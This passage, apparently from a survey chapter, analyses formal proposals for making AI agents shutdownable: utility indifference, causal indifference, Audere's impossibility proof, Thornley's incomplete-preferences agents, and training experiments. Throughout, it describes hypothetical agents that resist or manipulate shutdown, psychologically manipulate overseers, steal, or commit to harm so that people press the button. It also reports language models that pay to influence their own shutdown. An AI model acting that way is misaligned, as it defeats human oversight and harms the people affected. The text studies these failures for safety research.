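The coin still lands tails half the time. But with the arm in place, the button stays up only after heads, so the expected UN given no press is 10. After tails, the compensation term gives the agent as much utility as if the coin had landed heads, so the agent would give up almost 5 units of UN to build the arm.

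This is compatible with the earlier result that the agent won't give up anything just to change the probability of a press. The arm appeals to the agent because it changes which outcomes occur without a press.

The good outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying 101. The agent could buy the ticket and build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the ticket loses. It values this plan at 100, so it would choose the plan over a safe job worth 10, even though it would almost certainly lose the ticket price and get itself shut down.

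The agent also wants to prevent presses that would follow good news. If its programmers tend to shut it down whenever something happens that UN rates very highly, it has an incentive to change its programmers. If it can't press the button itself, it may commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people will press it. The function therefore violates the desiderata against preventing and causing a press, even though the agent is indifferent to the probability of a press.

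The agent can be dynamically consistent. It maximizes the same U before and after the toss and has no reason to regret the arm when it presses the button.

The name for this behaviour comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who criticized evidential decision theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". With the arm in place, an unpressed button is evidence of heads, but building the arm doesn't cause heads. Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this. They expect the neglect of shutdown equipment to be harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation itself.

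### Giving each case a fixed weight

Another approach discussed by Arbital drops the compensation term and gives the two cases fixed weights. Before a press, the agent chooses the act a that maximizes, for example,

0.75 × E[UN | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[US | press; a].

The agent behaves as if the chance of a press were always 0.25, so it doesn't try to change that chance. It also has a reason to keep its shutdown equipment working. In the earlier example, dismantling the shutdown routine gained 0.5 under UN and lost 5 under US. Weighted by 0.75 and 0.25, the gain counts for 0.375 and the loss for 1.25, so the agent keeps the routine.

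But the agent still manages the news. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of striking the Earth, which is very bad under UN. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The asteroid now misses in every case where the button isn't pressed, so the first term rises. The agent acts as if it had cut the chance of a strike from 99% to 25%. It could also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

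Arbital distinguishes this from a simpler failure, in which the agent tries to get the button pressed because a strike is less bad under US than under UN. Fixed weights do prevent the simpler failure.

Arbital also warns that treating one probability as fixed could interfere with Bayesian updating or dynamic consistency, and it is easy to construct a case where it does. Suppose the programmers look worried with probability 0.9 if they are going to press the button and 0.1 if they aren't. After seeing a worried look, the agent can prepare for shutdown, which lowers UN by 1 if they don't press the button and raises US by 2 if they do.

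| Standpoint | Cost of preparing | Gain from preparing |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing their faces | 0.75 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.075 | 0.25 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.45 |
| After seeing a worried look | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 |

The agent plans to prepare if the programmers look worried, then abandons the plan when they do. If it had updated the weights by conditionalizing, the weight on a press would have risen from 0.25 to 0.75, and it would have kept the plan.

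### Looking for a stable action

The researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered choosing accurate weights. The agent looks for an act that is best when it treats the chance of a press as fixed at q, the actual chance of a press given that act. Arbital calls this a stable action.

But there may not be one. Suppose an asteroid strike lowers both UN and US by 100, and the agent controls the button. The agent initially gives a press a weight of 0.1.

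| Weight on a press | Best plan | Actual chance of a press under this plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Press only if the asteroid strikes | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | Press only if the asteroid misses | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | Press only if the asteroid strikes | 0.99 |

The agent always prefers the strike to happen in the case with less weight, but acting on that preference changes which case is more likely. So the agent alternates between the last two rows forever.

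Randomizing between the plans wouldn't help. If the weights matched the actual probabilities under a plan, the plan's apparent loss would equal its ordinary expected loss, which is 99 for every plan because the button has no effect on the asteroid. But for any fixed weights, one of the two plans in the table has an apparent loss of 50 or less. So no plan, randomized or not, is the best one under weights that are accurate for it.

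### Supposing that something else moves the button

Olah and Taylor's actual proposal replaced ordinary conditioning with a causal supposition. To condition on no press, you consider only the possibilities in which nobody presses the button. To suppose do(no press), in Pearl's notation, you imagine that something from outside holds the button up, while everything that doesn't depend on the button stays the same. The coin is still fair on this supposition, so the agent expects a UN of 5 with or without the arm and has no use for it. The asteroid still has a 99% chance of striking.

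*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, a post by Taylor that credits Olah with the idea, states it more generally. The agent chooses an action to improve some quantity, ignoring any effect the action has through a second quantity. For example, it might try to increase its reward signal but ignore any effect from changing the program that calculates the reward, so it has no incentive to rewrite that program. A commenter objected with a case in which the second quantity always matches the agent's action, so the agent's ordinary utility is always 0. Under Taylor's definition, the best choice is to randomize evenly between two actions, with an apparent expected utility of 0.5 that the agent will never get.

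#### A die that sometimes controls the button

In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016), Taylor shows how to build this kind of supposition into a utility function. Before anyone can press the button, a three-sided die is rolled where the agent can't see it. With a very small probability ε, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down. With the same probability, a mechanism presses it automatically. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility is

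- q × UN if the mechanism holds the button up,
- (1 − q) × US if the mechanism presses it,
- 0 if the button works normally.

The agent cares only about the two rare cases, in which pushing the button or guarding it makes no difference, so it has no reason to do either. Before it sees the button, it optimizes a weighted average of UN and US, which means gathering resources and putting off important decisions. Afterwards, it optimizes whichever function applies. Since the agent has a single utility function over histories that include the roll, it can also be dynamically consistent.

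Taylor gives two reasons why the design fails. The first is that the agent makes bad bets, because it acts as if the button's position had nothing to do with whether people push it. Suppose people push the button with probability 0.5, and someone offers a bet that pays out if they push it but it stays up. The agent would pay up to half the prize, because people still push half the time when the mechanism is holding the button up. But the mechanism almost never operates, so the bet is nearly worthless.

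The second problem, which Taylor credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is more serious. If people push the button and nothing happens, they will try to stop the agent by other means, perhaps with bombs. That would reduce UN in one of the cases the agent cares about. So the agent has an incentive to prevent people from resisting after the button fails, for instance by manipulating them psychologically. Taylor considers telling people not to use bombs a brittle and unrealistic solution.

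Both problems arise because the agent ignores almost everything that is likely to happen. Arbital describes a similar concern about the original proposal, that the agent may give the actual world little or no probability because it can't account for the real correlations between the button and everything else.

#### What causal indifference repairs

Carey and Everitt call the approach causal indifference. In their version, a person may or may not request a shutdown, and the agent maximizes

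E[UN | do(no request)] + E[US | do(request)],

where US is −k if the agent fails to shut down and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses a k large enough that no gain under UN could make up for disobedience.

This gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. With the earlier figures for the agent that could dismantle its shutdown routine, keeping the routine is worth 10 + 6 = 16 and dismantling it is worth 10.5 + 1 = 11.5. For the same reason, the agent avoids building subagents that won't shut down. In Carey and Everitt's theorem, utility indifference produces obedience only if the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier. Causal indifference requires only that some available policy obeys.

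Causal indifference also requires the agent to be ready to obey even if it expects no request, because it evaluates what would happen if someone made one. Under utility indifference, the theorem guarantees obedience only to requests that might actually arrive, given how the agent behaves. Unlike ordinary conditioning, causal indifference doesn't need every request to have a positive probability.

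Causal indifference doesn't give the agent a reason to keep people properly informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a person is equally likely to prefer that the agent shut down or carry on, and the agent's ordinary reward includes a bonus for manipulating them. A manipulated person may not request a shutdown they would want. The causally indifferent agent manipulates the person, whose expected utility is then −0.25, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down. The agent does this to get the bonus, not to prevent the request. Because it ignores how the manipulation affects the request, this harm doesn't count against the bonus.

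Causal indifference doesn't rule out the paperclip bet either. The bet adds one paperclip if nobody presses the button. If somebody does press it, only US counts, and US doesn't depend on the number of paperclips.

Carey and Everitt propose that the agent instead maximize its reward subject to the three requirements in their behavioural replacement for corrigibility. Such an agent meets the requirements by construction. But every requirement except obedience refers to the person's true utility function, and a designer who could write that function down would need a shutdown button much less.

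### Northland and Southland

Audere proves that some of these difficulties will affect any design. Let E be an event that the agent should be indifferent to, such as a press. The proof concerns two conditions:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two acts make E equally likely and the first has a higher expected utility, the agent prefers the first.
- **Weak indifference.** If the first act has a higher expected utility than the second given E, and also given not-E, the agent prefers the first.

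The first condition requires the agent to pursue its goal sensibly when its choice doesn't affect the probability of E. The second forbids it from giving up utility to change that probability. Audere reads them as precise versions of the desiderata of Soares and colleagues.

In the example, Northland and Southland are at war, and exactly one of them will win. The agent can make money by betting on the result, but its designers want it to be indifferent to who wins. It sends its bet by courier to one of the two countries. The courier is also an eloquent peace campaigner who tries to persuade the king of whichever country he visits to surrender, which leaves that country with only a 0.1 chance of winning. He charges an extra 0.1 for carrying a bet against the country he is visiting.

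| Option | Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NS | Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS | Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| SN | Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The two conditions settle four comparisons.

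1. NN and NS both give Northland a 0.1 chance of winning, and NS has the higher expected utility. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers NS to NN.
2. SS is better than NS if Northland wins (0 against −0.1) and if Southland wins (1.0 against 0.9). By weak indifference, the agent prefers SS to NS.
3. SS and SN both give Northland a 0.9 chance of winning, and SN has the higher expected utility. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers SN to SS.
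4. NN is better than SN if Northland wins (1.0 against 0.9) and if Southland wins (0 against −0.1). By weak indifference, the agent prefers NN to SN.

So the agent prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN. Whichever option it picks, it prefers another. If it is naive, someone could charge it for every switch and bring it back to where it started.

Audere argues that one can construct four options like these for any utility function that distinguishes between at least two outcomes. A particular agent may never face such a choice, but no general method can produce an agent that satisfies both conditions in every situation and avoids cyclic preferences.

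### Why the two conditions clash

Weak indifference applies the sure-thing principle to an event E that the agent can influence. It requires the agent to reason by cases even if its choice makes E more or less likely. Reasoning by cases is reliable only when the choice doesn't affect how likely the event is. In Jeffrey's variant of Savage's example, buying the property helps the wrong candidate, so this reasoning gives the wrong answer.

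We can see where it fails by splitting up the difference between two acts. Let p be the probability of E under act B, and p + d its probability under act A. Then A's expected utility minus B's is

p × (A's advantage given E) + (1 − p) × (A's advantage given not-E) + d × (A's utility given E − A's utility given not-E).

If the event is act-independent, d is zero and the last term disappears. An act that is better in both cases then has higher expected utility, so the same act satisfies both conditions.

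If d isn't zero, the last term can outweigh the others. This happens in the comparison of SS with NS, where E is a Northland victory. SS is better by 0.1 whoever wins, because the agent saves the courier's fee. But SS also raises Northland's chance of winning by 0.8, and the agent has bet on Southland, so it loses 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 in expectation. SS is therefore worse overall by 0.7. Weak indifference requires the agent to ignore the 0.8 loss, since that is its incentive to influence the war.

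This produces the cycle. The agent counts a gain of 0.7 in each of steps 1 and 3, and loses 0.7 in each of steps 2 and 4, even though it has to regard those switches as improvements.

An ordinary expected-utility maximizer avoids the cycle by violating weak indifference, while the 2015 agent violates sane pure bets. Suppose a Northland victory means the button is not pressed. The 2015 agent considers only the column for a Northland victory, so it ranks the options, from best to worst, NN, SN, SS, NS. This ranking agrees with steps 2, 3 and 4 but not with step 1. The agent therefore chooses NN, which is really worth 0.1, over NS, which is worth 0.8.

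A commenter translated the story into more realistic terms. Sending the courier to Northland stands for acting in a way that looks dangerous, so that people will probably shut the agent down. Betting on Northland stands for starting costly long-term projects that would need winding down after a shutdown, and betting on Southland stands for cautious work that people can interrupt at any time. On this reading, the 2015 agent's favourite option is to look so dangerous that a shutdown is likely, while starting projects that pay off only if it isn't shut down.

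### Which condition to give up

Several people who commented on Audere's proof doubted that a corrigible agent should satisfy both conditions. One objected to sane pure bets. Suppose an AI is designed to make people more intelligent. It could run careful studies and work with people as it enhances them, or it could release a virus that boosts intelligence and also makes everyone love the AI and never want to shut it down. The shutdown button is unlikely to be pressed under either plan, and the virus produces the benefits sooner. Sane pure bets therefore favours the virus, which a corrigible agent should not release.

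The commenter concluded that the agent needs counterfactuals, and sketched a rule that gives fixed weights to E[UN | do(no press)] and E[US | do(press)]. This is close to causal indifference. The commenter thought that no utility function represented such an agent, but Taylor's die provides one if the designer can build the mechanism. It is also unclear whether the rule would stop the AI from releasing the virus. Supposing nobody presses the button, releasing the virus still scores higher under UN, so US would have to penalize it heavily enough to outweigh that gain.

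Another suggestion was to let the agent care only about what happens if there is no press. Among acts that make a press equally likely, it would choose the one with the highest expected utility given no press. This breaks the symmetry between the two countries and so removes the cycle. Someone replied that the agent would then accept a bet that wins one cent if nobody presses the button and loses a million dollars if somebody does. The commenter accepted this, arguing that an AI with a shutdown button shouldn't be making plans to secure good outcomes for itself after a press. That is a fair point about the agent's own plans, but other people would have to pay the million dollars.

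Others rejected indifference itself. One argued that a corrigible agent should want to shut down if its users want it to. Someone else replied that such an agent also has an interest in what its users want, which it can satisfy either by being helpful or by misleading them about how helpful it is. Another commenter noted that a shutdown can be evidence that things are going badly, in which case the agent has a reason not to be indifferent to it.

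Randomization, which has also been tried as a way out, doesn't remove the cycle, because the two conditions still require the same preferences between the original options. It is a sensible way to choose among the four options if the agent may consider only expected utility and the overall odds. NS and SN are equally good, and an agent that tosses a fair coin between them gets 0.8 on average and leaves each country with an even chance of winning.

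Audere doesn't claim that the shutdown problem is unsolvable, and recommends looking for agents that violate one or both conditions in limited ways that don't make them unsafe. Sane pure bets seems easier to relax than weak indifference. An agent that violates weak indifference will sometimes accept a loss to influence whether people can stop it. An agent that violates sane pure bets wastes resources, and its designers can limit the damage by restricting which long-term commitments it may make. But the designers would also have to stop it from managing the news, which can involve harming people so that someone presses the shutdown button.

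Audere also considers a simpler form of indifference, under which the agent is indifferent between two acts if they are equally good given E and equally good given not-E. Together with sane pure bets, this implies weak indifference. Suppose A is better than B in both cases, and let C be an act that is as good as A in each case but makes E as likely as B does. The agent prefers C to B by sane pure bets and is indifferent between A and C by the simpler condition, so it prefers A to B.

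The argument works only if C is among the acts the agent can compare, and a commenter asked how one would construct such an act. The argument also assumes that if the agent has no preference between A and C, it prefers A to anything it likes less than C. That holds if the agent regards A and C as equal in value, but an agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options without regarding them as equal.

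## Agents with incomplete preferences about when they are shut down

Compensation makes an agent value running and shutting down equally, but if the value of either one later changes, the agent will prefer one to the other. Thornley looks for a lack of preference that survives such changes, starting from three theorems about which agents will interfere with a shutdown button.

### From preferring an outcome to acting on it

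In the setting of the first theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose these acts make the chance of a press 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, use no resources, and have no other effects. According to the theorem, if the agent prefers what it expects to get without a press to what it expects to get after one, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause one.

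The theorem assumes six conditions on how the agent ranks lotteries, but it doesn't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, and a trajectory is a full sequence of situations and actions.

1. Option Set Independence: how the agent ranks two lotteries doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
2. Transitivity.
3. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X and a correspondingly lower chance of Y.
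4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't care how probability divides between them.
5. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care whether it tried to influence the button, apart from the results.
6. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, given each act and each situation that might follow, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each act gives it.

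Under Backward Induction, the agent treats each act as the lottery it leads to. Without it, the agent could prefer one lottery to another and still not see that preventing a press would give it the better one. Leaving the button alone gives an even chance of the pressed and unpressed outcomes, while preventing a press raises the chance of the unpressed outcome to 0.9. By condition 5, each outcome is as good after tampering as without it. Better Chances then implies that an agent that prefers the unpressed outcome also prefers to prevent a press.

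Thorstad notes that some authors reject backward induction as a rule for choosing over time. But this version is weak, because it only requires the agent to predict its later choices and lets those choices depend on the past. A resolute agent can therefore satisfy it by predicting that it will stick to its plan. An agent that violated it wouldn't think even one step ahead, and Thornley doubts that such an agent could be useful.

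### Why indifference is fragile

The theorem has no consequences for an agent that lacks a preference between the two outcomes. Thornley's second theorem shows why such an agent is hard to design if its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two lotteries it either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find between zero and five in either a short trajectory or a long one. This gives 36 pairs of a short trajectory and a long one. For a given length, the agent prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between finding three facts in a short trajectory and two in a long one, then by transitivity it prefers finding three in a long trajectory to finding three in a short one. Each short trajectory can therefore have at most one long trajectory that the agent ranks equally with it, so the agent can be indifferent in at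 most six of the 36 pairs. If its preferences are complete, it has a preference about when it is shut down in at least 30 pairs.

By the third theorem, a patient agent will give up some earnings to act on such preferences. Suppose the agent is indifferent between shutting down after earning 5 and staying on to earn another 5. If it would give up 1 now to gain 3 later, it prefers earning 4 and then 8 to earning 5 and then 5. It therefore also prefers earning 4 and then 8 to earning 5 and shutting down, which means it would give up 1 to keep running. Thornley shows that the more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

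Incomplete preferences avoid this result, because an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the example of someone choosing ice cream. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though you prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If you had been indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, you would now prefer the mint with chips to pistachio. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap.

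### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where length is the time until shutdown. An agent that likes paperclips might prefer a short trajectory with three paperclips to a short one with two, and likewise for long trajectories. But it would have no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however many paperclips either contained. "Prefer" here describes behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

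Thornley argues that this agent need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent gives some probability to every possible length of time before shutdown, whatever it does. If it gave a length zero probability and updated by conditionalization, no evidence could ever raise that probability. So in practice the agent chooses between lotteries that cover the same lengths, and it can have preferences between those.

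Three further conditions imply that the agent also lacks preferences between lotteries that cover different trajectory lengths. Thornley adds that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between options when it has no preference between them. If you are happy to let a wheel pick your ice cream, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Together, these conditions imply Neutrality. A neutral agent reliably chooses a lottery that is at least as good as another given each length, and better given at least one, even if the other makes a long trajectory more likely.

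Here is Thornley's example with two lengths.

| Option | Paperclips if the trajectory is short | Paperclips if it is long | Chance that it is long | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because that gives it one more paperclip whichever length it gets.

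Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose one option earns $1 at once and nothing later, while another earns nothing at once and $3 later if the agent is still running. The first is better given a short trajectory and the second given a long one. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Let u_l(X) be the expected utility of lottery X given that the trajectory has length l. The agent chooses X over Y if

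Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y),

where the sums run over every length that has a positive probability. The investment scores 0 + 3 = 3, and taking the money at once scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

The sum needs a common scale to compare gains at different lengths. The designers set this scale by training the agent to be indifferent between certain pairs of lotteries. An extra dollar in a short trajectory might then count for as much as an extra dollar in a long one. The proof uses this rate to move utility between lengths. The investment is written (0, 3), for a utility of 0 in the short trajectory and 3 in the long one. By Neutrality, the agent prefers it to (0, 2.5). Moving 1.25 from the long trajectory to the short one turns (0, 2.5) into (1.25, 1.25), which the agent regards as equally good. By Neutrality, the agent prefers (1.25, 1.25) to (1, 1), so by transitivity it prefers the investment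 to (1, 1).

The sum doesn't include the probabilities of the two lengths. The agent behaves like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down, although it may know that it can. Designers can change the scale to make it act as if any given length were more or less likely. Compensated agents, by contrast, act as if shutdown will never happen. The rule resembles the proposal to give press and no press fixed weights, but it applies to every possible shutdown time.

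### Where the agent still does harm

Resisting shutdown usually takes time or energy that the agent could use for its goals, so a neutral agent usually won't resist. Thornley discusses some exceptions, such as an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. The agent has no interest in the button itself, so installing several buttons in different places should solve the problem.

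A harder exception arises if successfully resisting shutdown would be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose the agent in the table expects to make 10 paperclips if it resists and gets a long trajectory. Resisting then scores 0 + 10, while allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so the agent resists. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would choose an attempt that barely changes its chances of surviving. That is plausible, but it depends on what the agent takes as evidence, which its designers may not know.

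Neutral agents are also reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares about its user's bank balance can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. It earns another $100 if it keeps running, but stealing cuts the chance that it keeps running from 0.99 to 0.01. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing. The agent still steals, because stealing earns a dollar more than working whether it is shut down early or keeps running.

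Thorstad compares this reasoning to the argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you end up in jail, you will have more money if you don't pay. That argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley argues that a neutral agent doesn't make this mistake, because you prefer staying out of jail, while the agent has no preference between a long trajectory and a short one. This defends the agent by its own standards, but the user still has $3 instead of $100.

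Thornley replies to the user that people can shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal. That works for faults that people can find and undo, but retraining may not reverse the damage done by a theft.

Audere's impossibility proof shows that some such loss is unavoidable. Neutrality is a form of weak indifference, so an agent that satisfies it can't also make sane pure bets in every situation. If a Northland victory meant a long trajectory and a Southland victory a short one, Neutrality+ would score the two bets actually worth 0.1 at 1.0, and the two worth 0.8 at 0.8.

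### Trading from A+ to B to A

Incomplete preferences can lead an agent, through a series of choices, to an option it likes less than one it gave up. Let A+ be a long trajectory with three paperclips, A a long one with two, and B a short one with one. An agent that has A+ has no preference between A+ and B, so it may swap A+ for B. It has no preference between B and A either, so it may then swap B for A, although it prefers A+ to A and could have kept A+. If it accepts each swap with probability 0.5, it ends up with A a quarter of the time. Someone could then charge it to return to A+ and offer the same swaps again.

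An agent that foresaw this money pump might protect itself by completing its preferences, and the second theorem would then apply again. Sami Petersen and others reply that the agent only needs to follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has turned down. An agent that has given up A+ for B would then refuse A. Thornley appeals more generally to resolute choice. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has argued that it is irrational to let past options affect your preferences in this way, but Thornley answers that a designer only needs to know whether an agent can do it.

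But the rule does replace some of the gaps with preferences. After giving up A+, the agent reliably chooses B over A, which on Thornley's behavioural definition is a preference for a short trajectory over a long one. The agent can also come to prefer a long trajectory over a short one. If it has turned down a short trajectory with five paperclips, it will choose a long one with none over a short one with four. An agent that had turned down many options could act much as if its preferences were complete, and would then care about when it shuts down.

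How much this matters depends on the agent's options. If Thornley is right that deployed agents always face lotteries covering the same lengths, they never have to choose between A and B. Neutrality+ gives them complete preferences between the lotteries they do face (at least when these cover finitely many lengths), so nobody can exploit a gap in their preferences. The gaps would matter mainly in training, where they determine how the agent later ranks lotteries. This seems a good answer to the pump from A+ to A, but the agent's preferences between lotteries covering the same lengths are dynamically inconsistent.

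### Before and after a coin toss

Thornley adapts the example in which an agent builds an arm to press its button after bad news. A coin will be tossed, and the agent will earn 2 whatever happens. If the coin lands heads, the agent will have a long trajectory but earn nothing more. If it lands tails, the agent has a 0.8 chance of a short trajectory and a 0.2 chance of a long one in which it earns another 3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown if the coin lands tails, which raises the chance of the long trajectory in that case to 0.8.

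Suppose the robot costs 0.1. The table shows how Neutrality+ scores the two options.

| Standpoint | Without the robot | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | 1.9 + 3.23 = 5.13 |
| After heads | 2 | 1.9 |
| After tails | 2 + 5 = 7 | 1.9 + 4.9 = 6.8 |

Before it sees how the coin lands, the agent prefers to build the robot and would pay up to about 0.42 for it. Once it sees the result, whether heads or tails, it will wish it hadn't paid. This violates dynamic consistency. The agent wants the robot because the robot makes more of the long trajectories follow tails, which raises the average payoff given a long trajectory from 2.5 to about 3.3. The agent is "managing the news": it pays to make a long trajectory stronger evidence of tails, without changing how the coin lands.

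Thornley accepts this and argues that it won't matter much in practice. The agent can manage the news only if it can commit itself in advance, since it won't want to resist once it has seen how the coin landed. Committing takes resources, and designers can make it take more. If the robot costs 1, the agent doesn't build it. The agent also has no reason to spend extra resources hiding what it is doing, so people will probably notice. And if committing takes few resources, the agent can do best by committing to shut down at once unless the news is extremely good, which is fairly harmless.

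But the argument about costly commitments conflicts with the earlier appeal to resolute choice. An agent that can stick to a plan doesn't need a robot. It can plan to resist after tails and then do so, even though by then it would prefer not to. Designers would have to make it resolute enough to refuse A after giving up A+, but not so resolute that it carries out a plan to resist shutdown.

### Training agents to choose at random

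Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested whether training can produce the gaps. They placed simple agents in small grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. In their main example, an agent has four moves, or eight if it presses the button. It can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button and a coin worth 3 by pressing it.

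An ordinary reward for coins teaches the agent to press the button every time. The researchers instead gave smaller rewards for lengths that the agent had already chosen often. Each agent played the same grid 64 times in a row. In round i, a coin of value c earned

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is 0.9, N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected given that length. Suppose that in the first four rounds the agent chose the long trajectory three times and the short one once. In the fifth round, the reward for a long trajectory is multiplied by 0.9, and the reward for a short one by about 1.11. The agent would gain by alternating, but it can't observe or remember its earlier rounds, so its best policy is to choose each length at random with equal probability and collect as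 much as possible given that length.

The researchers trained ten agents on each kind of reward, each for 131,072 rounds. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if the agent picks two lengths equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. They measured usefulness by the share of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it chose.

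| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Discounted for repeated lengths | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The new reward made the agents choose almost evenly between the two lengths, and they learned to collect coins about as quickly as the other agents. In another grid, the researchers stopped dividing by m, so that one length could offer much more than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when one coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. An agent scores 0.5 if it chooses the rarer length about 11% of the time.

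Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness doesn't count all the coins an agent gives up. An agent that presses the button half the time collects about 2.5 on average, while one that always presses it collects 3. If the button led to a coin worth 1,000, the loss would be far larger, and the usefulness score wouldn't reflect it. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because an agent that maximized total coins would have to prefer long trajectories. They also expect deployed agents to face lotteries and not choose at random in this way. But the stealing example shows that an agent can lose most of the available money even then.

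The experiment also left open whether agents that choose at random between known lengths will refuse to pay to influence uncertain ones. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the training to neural-network agents, including language models, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. A LessWrong summary of the same title reports a test, different from the training, in which language models could pay to influence when they shut down. Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for Qwen and from 0.53 to zero for Llama. These are large improvements, but a neutral agent would never pay, and both models still did so with an average probability above 0.2.

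### When someone has asked the agent to shut down

Thorstad questions whether the first theorem describes the situations people worry about. The theorem concerns unconditional preferences, because nobody in its setting has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may make this request, and argues that the agent's preferences conditional on a request can be quite different from its unconditional ones.

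One reason is that the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Suppose shutting down is worth 0, and carrying on is worth 10 unless it causes a disaster, in which case it is worth −100. The agent thinks the probability of disaster is 0.01, so carrying on has an expected value of 8.9. People request a shutdown with probability 0.95 if carrying on would cause a disaster and 0.05 if it wouldn't. After a request, the agent raises the probability of disaster to about 0.16. The expected value of carrying on falls to about −7.7, so the agent prefers to shut down.

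The theorem still applies to this agent, and implies that it will try to get its button pressed, since it now prefers the pressed outcome. The disagreement is about how many agents would still want to carry on after a request. If the disaster were worth only −20 to the agent, carrying on would still be worth about 5.2 after the same request, and the agent would try to prevent a press. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest for catastrophes, which are the cases Thorstad sets out to discuss.

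Thorstad's other reason is that an agent may care about having respected a request. It would then distinguish between shutting down when asked and resisting, even if everything else were the same, and so violate condition 5. Thornley doubts that designers could train an aversion to button manipulation that is general and strong enough to rely on. Thorstad responds that designers would need to train this aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop.

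Thorstad concedes that defenders of the theorem could assume that agents will badly misunderstand human preferences or not care about them, but thinks they would have to argue for this assumption. An agent that wants only paperclips may learn from a shutdown request that people dislike its plan, but this gives it no reason to expect fewer paperclips if it continues. Thornley intends the proposal as a safeguard against such agents, in case attempts to give them better goals fail.

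Defenders can also point out that an agent may be able to disable its shutdown button before anyone has asked it to stop, when it has no request to update on. Whether it leaves the button working then depends on whether it expects to learn something it would want to know from a future request.

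## Deferring to people because learning is valuable

An agent has a reason to leave its shutdown button working if it expects to learn something useful from a person's decision to press it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built on this idea in the off-switch game, which models a robot that tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is. Their argument resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers expected utility.

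### Good's theorem

The agent in the earlier example can choose between a job that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 0 and a smaller task worth 6. Its best plan has an expected value of 13 if it can find out how the job will go before choosing, but only 10 if it must choose now, so the information is worth 3 to the agent.

More generally, suppose an agent will learn which event in a partition E₁, …, Eₙ is true before it chooses an act. Let EU(f) be the expected utility of act f, and EU(f | Eᵢ) its conditional expected utility given Eᵢ. Good's theorem is that

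p(E₁) × max EU(f | E₁) + … + p(Eₙ) × max EU(f | Eₙ) ≥ max EU(f),

where each maximum is over the acts available. The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

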